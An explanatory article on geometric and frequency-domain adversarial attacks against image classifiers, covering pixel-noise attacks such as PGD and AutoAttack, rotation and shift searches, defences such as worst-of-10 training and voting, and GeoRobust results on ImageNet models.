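# Geometric and Frequency-Domain Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers

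## What changes when an attack moves pixels or edits frequencies instead of adding noise?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values, scores every label on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign", and returns the label with the highest score. A classifier that does well on ordinary test photographs can still fail on pictures that someone has altered on purpose. Szegedy and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a change too small to see could change a network's answer, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. The term now covers any input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person would still give it the original label.

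Most research on adversarial attacks deals with noise, where the attacker slightly raises some pixel values and lowers others. A geometric attack keeps the colours but moves the content, by rotating the image a few degrees, shifting it sideways or warping it. A frequency-domain attack treats the image as a sum of waves and changes selected frequencies. Low frequencies vary slowly across the image and make up broad shading, while high frequencies vary quickly and make up fine texture and edges.

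*The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) writes r for the change an attacker picks from an allowed set, and T_r(x) for the image x after that change. With noise, r is an array the size of the image and T_r(x) is x + r. With a rotation, r is an angle and T_r(x) is the image rotated by that angle. The notation extends to frequency edits if r lists the changes to the strengths of the image's frequency components. In each case, the attacker looks for an allowed r that changes the classifier's label.

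The threat model covers both the allowed set and what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies an attack as white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and parameters. This attacker can compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each input value to make the model do worse. A black-box attacker can only send in images and read the output, which may be a set of confidence scores or just the final label. Without access to gradients, the attacker may build the adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning it also fools the target. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the model must output a label chosen beforehand.

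### The standard pixel attack

An attack that adds noise must be limited, because unlimited noise could replace the whole image. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which caps the size of the noise δ. Size is usually measured by the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

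On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one brightness level of an 8-bit image is 1/255. A common L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets every value change by up to eight levels. The photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so 3,072 values. If all of them change by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the noise is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A usual L2 budget for the same photographs is 0.5. An attacker who spreads this evenly can change each value by a little over two brightness levels, but can instead change a few pixels by much more.

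The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, which grows as the model's scores fit that label worse. The most common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this problem the inner half of a larger one. The outer half adjusts the model's weights so that even the worst allowed noise produces a small loss. This method is called adversarial training, and the model learns from attacked versions of its training images.

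*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small noise matters. If the model has 3,072 weights of average size 0.01 and the attacker pushes every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, although no pixel has visibly changed. As the image gets larger, the effect on the score grows while the L-infinity norm of the noise stays fixed. The paper's fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a neural network by computing the gradient of the loss once and moving each value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

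Networks are not linear, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

δ(k+1) = Π [ δ(k) + α · sign( ∇L(x + δ(k), y) ) ].

At each round the attacker recomputes the gradient ∇L at the current image, takes a step of size α, and applies the projection Π, which returns the noise to the allowed set. Under an L-infinity budget the projection clips each value separately. Take a pixel that starts at 0.500, with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. After four steps upward it stands at 0.531; a fifth would carry it to 0.539, and the projection puts it back to 0.531. Under an L2 budget the attacker divides the gradient by its own length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole noise pattern if it has grown too long. (The name says descent although the attacker climbs. Descent on the negative loss is the same thing.)

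PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, which makes a model look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of these failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the right class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by a thousand can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions. Researchers call the general problem gradient masking.

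AutoAttack, the test that Croce and Hein built in response, runs four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
- The same algorithm with a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot flatten. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
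- FAB, which looks for the smallest noise that causes an error, where PGD looks for the largest loss inside the budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that reads only the model's scores and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. This matters because attacks that look equally strong on average often break different images. For 49 published defences without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13.

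RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, still uses AutoAttack for its scores. Its CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 held 98 models when *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that a score at a single ε doesn't show how quickly a model weakens as the budget grows. They prefer a curve that gives, for each ε, the share of images the model still classifies correctly under every noise pattern up to that size. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. AutoAttack scores also don't measure robustness to geometric changes such as rotation, because all four of its component attacks add noise within a norm budget.

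Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. It is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. Many papers on transfer and on frequency-domain attacks instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack changes the prediction as intended. Converting between the two requires knowing which images the success rate counts. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 45 of those, robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if it counts only the 90 images the model had right, and 55% if it counts all 100 and treats the ten original mistakes as successes.

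### Moving the content

A rotation with a shift has only three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift a and a vertical shift b. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, place the origin at the centre of the image and send the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b.

The attacker maximises the same loss as before, but over θ, a and b. These are only three numbers, compared with 268,203 for a noise attack on a 299 × 299 colour image, so the attacker can try a whole grid of combinations without computing a gradient. More elaborate warps give every pixel its own displacement, so they have more parameters.

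The new positions rarely fall on the pixel grid. With θ = 30° and no shift, a pixel ten places from the centre along the horizontal axis lands at (8.66, 5.00), and there is no pixel 8.66. Software usually gets round this by working backwards. For each pixel of the new image it computes the point in the old image from which the content came, and then estimates the colour at that point from the four pixels around it. The common estimate is bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction p of the way from the left pair of pixels to the right pair, and a fraction q of the way from the top pair to the bottom pair, its value is

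When an attack moves pixels, it may need to sample the image at a point between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation computes the value there as (1 − p)(1 − q) · top left + p(1 − q) · top right + (1 − p)q · bottom left + pq · bottom right, where p and q are the point's horizontal and vertical distances from the top-left pixel, as fractions of the pixel spacing.

If the top pair has values 0.2 and 0.6, the bottom pair has 0.4 and 0.8, p = 0.25 and q = 0.5, then the four weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, with nearer pixels weighted more heavily, and the new pixel gets 0.4. This result varies smoothly with p and q, except where the point crosses from one group of four pixels to the next. A white-box attacker can therefore compute how a slightly larger angle changes the loss and follow that gradient to increase it, much as PGD does with pixel values.

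Moving pixels also pushes some content out of the frame. Rotating a rectangular image leaves its corners empty, and Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black in their main tests. The altered image therefore differs from the original in its borders and in the slight blur from interpolation, as well as in position.

### A row of eight pixels as waves

The frequency description is easiest to see on a single row. Take eight pixels that alternate between white and black: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The Fourier transform compares the row with waves that complete 0, 1, 2 and so on cycles across it. For N pixels x₀, x₁, … the weight of the wave with k cycles is

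Xₖ = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

The exponential is a compact way to write a cosine and a sine together. Each weight is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives the position of its crests. For the striped row, X₀ is the sum of the pixels, 4. The wave with four cycles alternates between +1 and −1, starting at +1, so X₄ is also 4. All other weights are zero. Dividing the weights by eight gives the row as a constant grey of 0.5 plus 0.5 times the fastest wave.

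The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does the same job with cosines alone and gives ordinary real numbers. JPEG compression uses it on blocks of eight by eight pixels. For a row of eight,

cₖ = sₖ · Σ xₙ · cos( πk(2n + 1)/16 ), with s₀ = 1/√8 and sₖ = 1/2 for the others.

A row with a single edge in the middle has the pixel values 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The slowest cosine, k = 1, has the values 0.98, 0.83, 0.56 and 0.20 at the first four pixels and the negatives of these values, in reverse order, at the last four. Only the first four pixels are white, so only their cosine values count. They add up to 2.56, and half of that gives c₁ = 1.28. The table lists all eight weights for the edge and for the stripes.

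| Wave k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1.41 | 1.28 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Stripes | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.28 |

Both rows have the same average brightness, so they have the same c₀. Apart from c₀, most of the edge's strength is in the slowest wave, and most of the stripes' strength is in the fastest. Adding the waves recovers the pixels exactly. For the first pixel of the edge, the waves contribute 0.50 + 0.63 − 0.19 + 0.08 − 0.02 = 1.00. A full image works the same way, with one transform along the rows and another along the columns.

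Raising the weight c₇ by 0.1 changes all eight pixels by amounts between 0.01 and 0.05, with alternating signs. The L2 norm of the change is exactly 0.1 because this version of the DCT preserves lengths. The largest single change is 0.049, which exceeds an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), so an attacker with that budget could change c₇ by at most 0.064. A frequency edit is therefore still additive noise, spread over the whole row in a particular pattern, and an attacker can hold it to the same budget as any other noise. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes most existing frequency-domain attacks in these terms, as PGD with an added transform and a mask that selects certain waves, with the projection onto the norm budget unchanged.

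### One pixel to the side

Geometric transformations do not fit that budget. Suppose an image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black and white. Shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, yet the two images look the same to a person. Each value changes by 1.0, the largest change possible and about 32 times a budget of 8/255. For an image of CIFAR-10 size, the L2 norm of the change is √3,072, or about 55, which is 110 times the usual budget of 0.5.

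Real photographs are less extreme. The same shift applied to a clear sky changes almost nothing, since neighbouring pixels already have similar values. The size of the change in norm depends on the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which matters little to a viewer when the whole scene moves together. Engstrom and colleagues make the general point that images close in a norm look alike, but images can look alike without being close. Raising ε until shifts fit inside doesn't solve the problem, because an L-infinity budget of 1.0 would admit every possible image along with the shifted stripes. Comparing the strength of a shift with the strength of noise therefore requires a measure other than pixel distance.

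In the frequency description the shift looks far tamer. Suppose the row moves s places and pixels that fall off one end return at the other, which is called a cyclic shift. The new row is yₙ = xₙ₋ₛ, with positions counted around the loop. Put this into the Fourier sum and rename n − s as m:

Yₖ = Σ xₘ · e^(−2πik(m + s)/N) = e^(−2πiks/N) · Xₖ.

The factor in front has magnitude 1, so |Yₖ| = |Xₖ| for every k. A cyclic shift therefore changes only the phase of each frequency, by an angle proportional to the frequency. This result is called the Fourier shift theorem. When a row of eight pixels shifts by one, the wave with one cycle turns by 45° and the wave with four cycles by 180°. For the stripes, X₄ goes from 4 to −4 while X₀ stays at 4. The row becomes 0.5 minus 0.5 times the fastest wave, so its pixels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

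A cyclic shift changes only the phases of an image's frequency components, so an attack that edits only magnitudes cannot produce one, while an attack that can change the phases freely can produce any of them. Phase also carries much of the information that makes a picture recognisable, because it determines where the edges fall. For example, a row of pixels and its mirror image have identical magnitudes and differ only in phase.

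The theorem belongs to the Fourier transform and does not carry over to the DCT. Shift the edge row by one place, to 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and c₁ drops from 1.28 to 0.69 while c₂ goes from 0 to −0.92. It also assumes whole pixels and a picture that wraps around. Moving the stripes by half a pixel shows how much the first assumption matters. Bilinear interpolation sets every new pixel to the average of a white and a black one, and the whole image turns a uniform grey. In a row of eight, a half-pixel shift of this kind multiplies the strength of the wave with k cycles by cos(πk/8). The slowest wave keeps 92% of its strength, the wave with three cycles keeps 38% and the fastest keeps nothing. Most rotations land between pixels, so in practice they remove some fine texture as well as moving the content, and a classifier that errs on a rotated image may be reacting to either. (Whole-pixel shifts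 have a complication of their own, aliasing, in which a network that skips pixels mistakes fast waves for slow ones.)

### The other meaning of "geometric"

Some papers call an attack geometric even though it moves nothing in the picture, because they are referring to the geometry of the space of images. Each image is a point in this space, which has one dimension per pixel value, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The classifier divides the space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes. Fawzi and colleagues discuss both senses of "geometric" in the same article, so it is useful for distinguishing them.

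In this second sense, the attacker uses the geometry of the decision boundary to search for noise. The smallest noise that changes the label, measured by the L2 norm, is as long as the distance from the image to the nearest point of the boundary, and it meets the boundary at a right angle. For example, a linear classifier with inputs u and v might compute the score 3u + 4v − 5 and give one label to positive scores and another to negative ones. The point (3, 4) scores 20. Its distance from the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), which is 20/5 = 4. The shortest route runs directly against that vector to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero, and any further step in that direction changes the label. DeepFool, a white-box attack, applies this calculation to a network. It approximates the curved boundary as flat, steps towards it, and recomputes until the label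 changes.

Fawzi and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, to change the predicted label, noise in a random direction must be larger than the best noise by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. They also present cross-sections in which a trained network's decision boundary is nearly flat along most directions and sharply curved along a few. Where the boundary is nearly flat, an attacker who sees only the predicted label can probe with slightly altered images, locate the boundary from where the label flips, and use its slope to estimate the shortest way across. The resulting image is the original plus a small amount of noise, subject to the same L2 or L-infinity budget as the output of PGD.

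## How do rotations and shifts change a classifier's answer?

Rotating an image can move it across a classifier's decision boundary, just as adding noise can. The first researchers to measure this were Fawzi and Frossard (2015). *Manitest* looks for the smallest combination of shift, rotation and scaling that changes the classifier's label. Angles and pixel distances have no common unit, so they measured a transformation's size by moving from the original image to the altered one in tiny steps and adding up the L2 norms of the changes. The method lays a grid over the possible transformations and searches outwards from the original image, smallest transformations first, until the label changes.

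Fawzi and Frossard applied it to small convolutional networks, which slide the same filters across the whole image. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10. Deeper networks withstood larger transformations, but a hardly perceptible transformation could still fool the deepest one on a typical image. That network had three layers and classified 77% of test images correctly.

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard's *Geometric Robustness of Deep Networks* (2018) introduced ManiFool, which also looks for small transformations but follows gradients instead of exploring a grid. Engstrom and colleagues gave a reason to distrust following gradients. They searched a preset range of rotations and shifts in three ways and compared how many errors each search found.

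### Three searches over the same range

The range covers rotations of up to 30° in either direction, combined with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The largest shift is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 24 pixels for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For ImageNet, the researchers used 299 × 299 pixel images and a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers.

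- The gradient search starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 PGD steps, each 1% of the parameter range, towards higher loss. It needs white-box access.
- The worst-of-10 search draws ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. It only needs to query the model.
- The grid search tries five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations. It also works by queries alone.

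The table gives the accuracy of the standard models on the untouched images, on images with a single random transformation, and under each search.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
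| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A single random transformation lowers the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, and the grid search reduces it to almost zero. The grid is coarse, with angles 2° apart and ImageNet shifts 12 pixels apart, so a finer one could find more errors.

Rotations lower accuracy more than shifts do. On the grid, the ImageNet model's accuracy is 60.4% with shifts alone and 45.0% with rotations alone. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy is 66.2% with shifts and 24.7% with rotations. It falls to 2.8% when the attacker may use both, so the model classifies many CIFAR-10 images correctly under every rotation alone and every shift alone on the grid, but misclassifies them under some combination of the two.

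### Why following the gradient fails

The gradient search uses the model's weights and takes 200 steps, yet on the two sets of photographs it does about as well as one random guess. The search isn't limited by the number of steps, because at 1% of the range per step, 200 steps in a constant direction would cross the range twice.

The gradient search gets stuck because of the shape of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual images and found many separate peaks, most of them low. Suppose an image has a low peak at 6°, where the classifier still gives the right label, and a high one at −22°, where it gives a wrong one. A gradient search that starts at 10° climbs to 6° and stops, because every small move from there lowers the loss. A random guess can land near −22° without passing through the lower values in between. When the researchers marked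 the angles that fooled the ImageNet model on 50 random images, the angles for a single image often fell in several separate ranges, with correct answers in between. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but large flat regions gave the gradient search no direction to follow.

The loss also has many peaks when PGD adds noise, but those peaks tend to be about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the attacker reaches. The number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference. A noise attack can adjust so many pixel values that it can almost always find some that still raise the loss. A search over only an angle and two shifts gets stuck wherever changing any of the three lowers the loss. Engstrom and colleagues say more cautiously that the low dimension of the problem "seems to make non-concavity a crucial obstacle."

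Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021), in *Beyond Lp Norms*, ran into the same problem with a wider set of changes. They attacked ImageNet classifiers with 24 transformations, including shear, perspective changes, blur, contrast and simulated fog, but had "very limited success" using gradients. The loss for a randomly chosen image rose and fell repeatedly as they varied the strength of a single transformation. They switched to trying 50 random settings and keeping the one that was worst for the classifier.

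A model can therefore look robust to rotation because the tester used the wrong search. Engstrom and colleagues also trained an ImageNet model on randomly rotated and shifted images. Its accuracy was 66.0% on untouched images and 66.1% under the gradient search, but only 32.9% under the grid search.

### Errors concentrate in some images

The ImageNet model classifies 63.4% of images correctly after one random transformation. If every image had the same chance of failing on each try, independently of other tries, only about 1% of images (0.634 to the tenth power) would be classified correctly in all ten tries. The observed share is 47.8%, so some images must fail under many of the transformations while others withstand nearly all of them.

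This is partly because the model gets 24% of the images wrong before any transformation, and most of those presumably stay wrong. An image from the other 76% stays correctly classified after a random transformation with a probability of about 63.4/76.0, or 0.83. If ten tries were independent, 0.83 to the tenth power of these images would survive all ten. That is about 12% of all images, still only a quarter of the observed figure. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 1.4%, against an observed 20.1%.

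About 16% of the ImageNet test images survive ten random tries but fail somewhere on the full grid, which suggests that some images fail for only a few transformations. If 20% of all transformations cause an error on an image, it has only an 11% chance of surviving ten random ones, so few such images belong to this group. If only 1% of transformations cause an error, the image survives ten tries about 90% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid points that caused errors for each image. Most images had only a few, but a significant minority failed on a fifth of the grid or more.

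The average success rate is therefore a poor guide for an attacker targeting a particular picture. The classifier gets some pictures wrong on the attacker's first or second guess, while others take hundreds of queries or are never misclassified within the range. Accidental errors also vary by picture, so a camera mounted at a slight angle will cause repeated mistakes on certain scenes and none on others.

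### Black borders and lost content

The black filling or the loss of content pushed out of the frame could by itself fool a classifier, so Engstrom and colleagues ran two controls.

In the first test, they surrounded each image with a black margin before transforming it, so that nothing fell outside the frame, and trained new models on images with the margin. The grid still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Lost content seems to explain part of the effect of shifts on CIFAR-10, because shifts alone reduced accuracy to 83.4% with the margin, compared with 66.2% in the main test. It doesn't explain the effect of rotations, which still reduced accuracy to 12.4%.

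In the second control, they filled the empty space with a mirror image of the adjoining content. The standard CIFAR-10 model scored 5.4% against the grid, so it fails even without black corners. The score reported alongside it for black filling is 8.1%, but the main results give 2.8%, so these scores are too inconsistent for a close comparison of the two fillings. Models do learn the filling they see in training, however. One trained on rotated images with black filling scored 59.9% against the grid with black filling and 40.6% with mirrored filling.

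Robustness to rotations and shifts also depends on how the network was trained. Standard ImageNet training already uses randomly cropped versions of each photograph, which vary in position and scale. When the network was trained without random crops, accuracy under the grid fell from 31.4% to 16.5%.

### Robustness to noise does not carry over

Adversarial training against pixel noise barely helps against rotations and shifts, even though it is meant to make a network less sensitive in general. The CIFAR-10 model trained on L-infinity noise scored 6.0% under the grid, compared with 2.8% for the standard model, and its accuracy on untouched images was 80.2% instead of 92.6%. On MNIST, noise training lowered accuracy under the grid from 26.0% to 1.2%. Most of that loss came from shifts, since under shifts alone the noise-trained model scored 34.1% and the standard model scored 89.8%.

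Engstrom and colleagues then combined the two methods by running PGD on top of a rotation and a shift. The losses in accuracy roughly added up. If noise of a given size lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points and rotation lowers it by 30, the combined attack lowers it by about 50. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, they would mostly cause errors on the same images, and the combined loss would be close to the larger of the two. A test with pixel noise alone therefore gives little information about how well a model will classify rotated images.

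### Training on rotated images

Randomly rotating and shifting the training images, a form of data augmentation, raises accuracy under the grid from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raises that accuracy by less than two points and lowers accuracy on untouched images by ten points. The augmented ImageNet model is more accurate on randomly transformed photographs (68.6%) than on upright ones (66.0%), presumably because very few of its training images were upright.

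Engstrom and colleagues tried two further methods. The first is adversarial training with the worst-of-10 search in place of PGD. At each step, the model classifies ten random transformations of each training image and learns from the one with the highest loss. Training takes about six times as long this way. Searching the full grid would approximate the worst case better, but training would take hundreds of times as long.

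The second method leaves the model unchanged and takes a vote. The system makes several copies of the incoming picture, rotates each by a random angle of up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of its size, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Voting relies on the finding that, for most images, only a few transformations cause errors. If the attacker has found a narrow range of angles that works, another random rotation will probably move the picture out of that range.

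| Training | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, grid | Grid with voting | ImageNet, untouched | ImageNet, grid | Grid with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 76.0% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 58.9% | 69.7% | 66.0% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 77.3% | 76.1% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| Worst of 10, wider range | 91.0% | 71.2% | 81.5% | 74.6% | 50.2% | 56.2% |

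The wider range in the last row allows rotations up to 40° and shifts up to about 13% of the image size, so training includes larger changes than the attacker is allowed to use. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training raises accuracy under the grid attack by 21 points without lowering accuracy on untouched images. That is unusual, since adversarial training against noise normally lowers clean accuracy, as it did for the CIFAR-10 model above.

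*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, robustness to a set of transformations does not reduce accuracy on unmodified images, provided that each image belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions and all images in that set have the same true label. Small rotations of a photograph come close to meeting this condition. L-infinity perturbations do not divide images into separate sets, because the perturbed versions of one image overlap with those of its neighbours.

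Yang and colleagues also improved the training method by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between the model's outputs for an image and for its transformed version. With the same limits of 30° and 3 pixels, this cut the remaining errors under attack on CIFAR-10 by about a fifth, which would raise a model's accuracy from, say, 70% to 76%. Training on randomly chosen transformations with the penalty roughly matched adversarial training without it and took much less computation.

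Whether the search during training justifies the extra computation is less settled. Sehwag and colleagues found that one random transformation per training step did about as well as worst-of-10 training, which contradicts the ImageNet results above. But they used a ten-class subset of ImageNet and a smaller network, and tested with 50 random tries. Random augmentation also helps a lot on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes too, so the advantage of worst-of-10 training may depend on how hard the classification task is.

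All these gains were measured against a particular search for adversarial transformations. Proving that no transformation in a range can change the label requires a certified defence.

### Is 30 degrees too much?

A person can easily see that a photograph has been rotated by 30°, especially from the black corners, whereas noise at 8/255 is hard to notice. One could object that the rotation attack succeeds because it is allowed a much more visible change.

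The objection is right about stealth. An attacker who has to get a picture past a human reviewer would do better with noise, and accuracy under a 30° grid is not directly comparable to accuracy at 8/255 because the budgets are not equivalent. Smaller rotations also do less damage. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a grid search over rotations of up to 10° lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 84% to 74.8%, and one over rotations of up to 30° lowered a similar classifier's accuracy from 81.2% to 66.4%. Both classifiers had training meant to make them robust to rotation, so a standard model would probably lose more.

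A visibly tilted photo of a dog can still be an adversarial example, because a person would still label it a dog. Yang and colleagues define their allowed changes as those that leave a human's label unchanged. In many uses of classifiers, no person checks the images either. People often take tilted pictures, and a system that labels uploads automatically has no upright original to compare them with.

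Errors also occur without large rotations. The shifts-only grid lowers the ImageNet model's accuracy by more than 15 points, and the shifted images look only slightly reframed. Fawzi and Frossard fooled their network on typical images with hardly perceptible transformations, although that network was small and weak by later standards. Shifting an image by a single pixel can change the answer of much larger networks.

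### Dividing the range instead of sampling it

A grid search needs many more queries when the attacker may also change the scale, because every added parameter multiplies the number of points to test. Random sampling needs fewer queries but misses rare failures. Wang and colleagues designed GeoRobust, a black-box search method, to query the classifier where the results are most useful.

The search measures the model's margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A negative margin means an error, so the search looks for the lowest value. It first queries the centre of the range, then divides the range into thirds, queries the new centres and selects which pieces to divide next. The method adapts DIRECT, a general optimisation algorithm from 1993.

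A made-up example with rotation alone shows the steps. The range runs from −20° to 20°.

1. The centre, 0°, has a margin of 2.0. The outer thirds have their centres at −13.3° and 13.3°, where the margins are 1.6 and 1.2.
2. All three pieces are equally wide, so the search divides the one with the lowest margin, on the right. The new centres are 8.9°, with a margin of 1.5, and 17.8°, with a margin of 0.3.
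3. The piece around 17.8° now has the lowest margin, but it reaches only 2.2° to either side. The piece around −13.3° has a margin of 1.6 and reaches 6.7° to either side, so it has more room to hide a dip. It could contain the lower value if the margin can change by more than about 0.29 per degree. The search doesn't know how steep the margin can be, so it divides both.

In general, the search divides a piece if, for some steepness K, the value at its centre minus K times its half-width is lower than for every other piece. High values of K favour wide, unexplored pieces, and low values favour pieces whose centre value is already low. Because the search always returns to neglected parts of the range, it avoids getting stuck in a local minimum, as gradient methods can. GeoRobust also selects more pieces to divide at each step than the original algorithm does, because a graphics processor can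 classify a batch of images in about the time it needs for one.

### What the guarantee assumes

GeoRobust provably gets as close as desired to the lowest margin if it runs for long enough. The proof assumes that the margin is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness never exceeds some maximum K anywhere in the range. Wang and colleagues prove that rotation, shift and scaling with bilinear interpolation have this property, and they rely on earlier work to show that the networks do too.

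After T rounds, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n),

where n is the number of parameters and K is measured on a range rescaled to have sides of length 1. With rotation, scaling and two shifts, n is 4. After 150 rounds the bound is 0.29 K, and halving it would take about sixteen times as many rounds. The formula therefore promises little at the budgets used in practice, although the search often does far better than the worst case.

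GeoRobust also reports an estimated lower limit for the margin and labels an image "verified" if that limit is positive. To calculate the limit, it uses the steepest slope seen so far as K. In the example, the steepest slope after the first division is 0.8 over 13.3°, or 0.06 per degree. The estimated limit is 1.2 − 0.06 × 6.7 = 0.8, so the image would count as verified after three queries. Two queries later, the search finds a margin of 0.3, which is below the estimated limit. The slope estimate rises to 0.20 and the limit drops to −0.15, which leaves the image undecided.

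The steepest observed slope is at most the true maximum and may be well below it. The estimate also assumes the worst transformation lies in the piece that currently looks worst. "Verified" here means a careful search found no sign of an error, which is weaker than a proof.

GeoRobust is an effective search method. Wang and colleagues ran it on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels (a tenth of the image) and scaling of up to 10%. It estimated the model's accuracy at 46%, using about 1,300 queries and 4.5 seconds per image. A grid of 100,000 transformations also gave 46% but took more than four minutes per image. Random sampling with 8,000 tries gave 49%, so at this budget it misses only the rarer failures.

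### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

The search was fast enough for Wang and colleagues to compare 18 pretrained classifiers over the same four-parameter range. The table shows twelve of them. "Under attack" is the share of images for which GeoRobust found no error, and "verified" is the share for which the estimated limit was also positive. Models with ViT, BEiT or Swin in their names are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and compute how the patches relate to one another.

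| Model | Parameters (millions) | Untouched | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Inception v3 | 24 | 73.6% | 28.2% | 24.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 24 | 75.0% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
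| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

Every model loses at least 20 points. The adversarially trained Inception network is hardly better than the ordinary version, which is consistent with what Engstrom and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

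Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust and that extra depth helps more than extra width. Larger models are more robust within some families. The larger BEiT beats the smaller one, and a large ViT that is not in the table reaches 49.2% under attack. Size explains little across families, since the nine models with 60 to 90 million parameters range from 23.4% to 56.4%. The two ViTs of almost equal size differ by 18 points, and the obvious difference between them is patch size.

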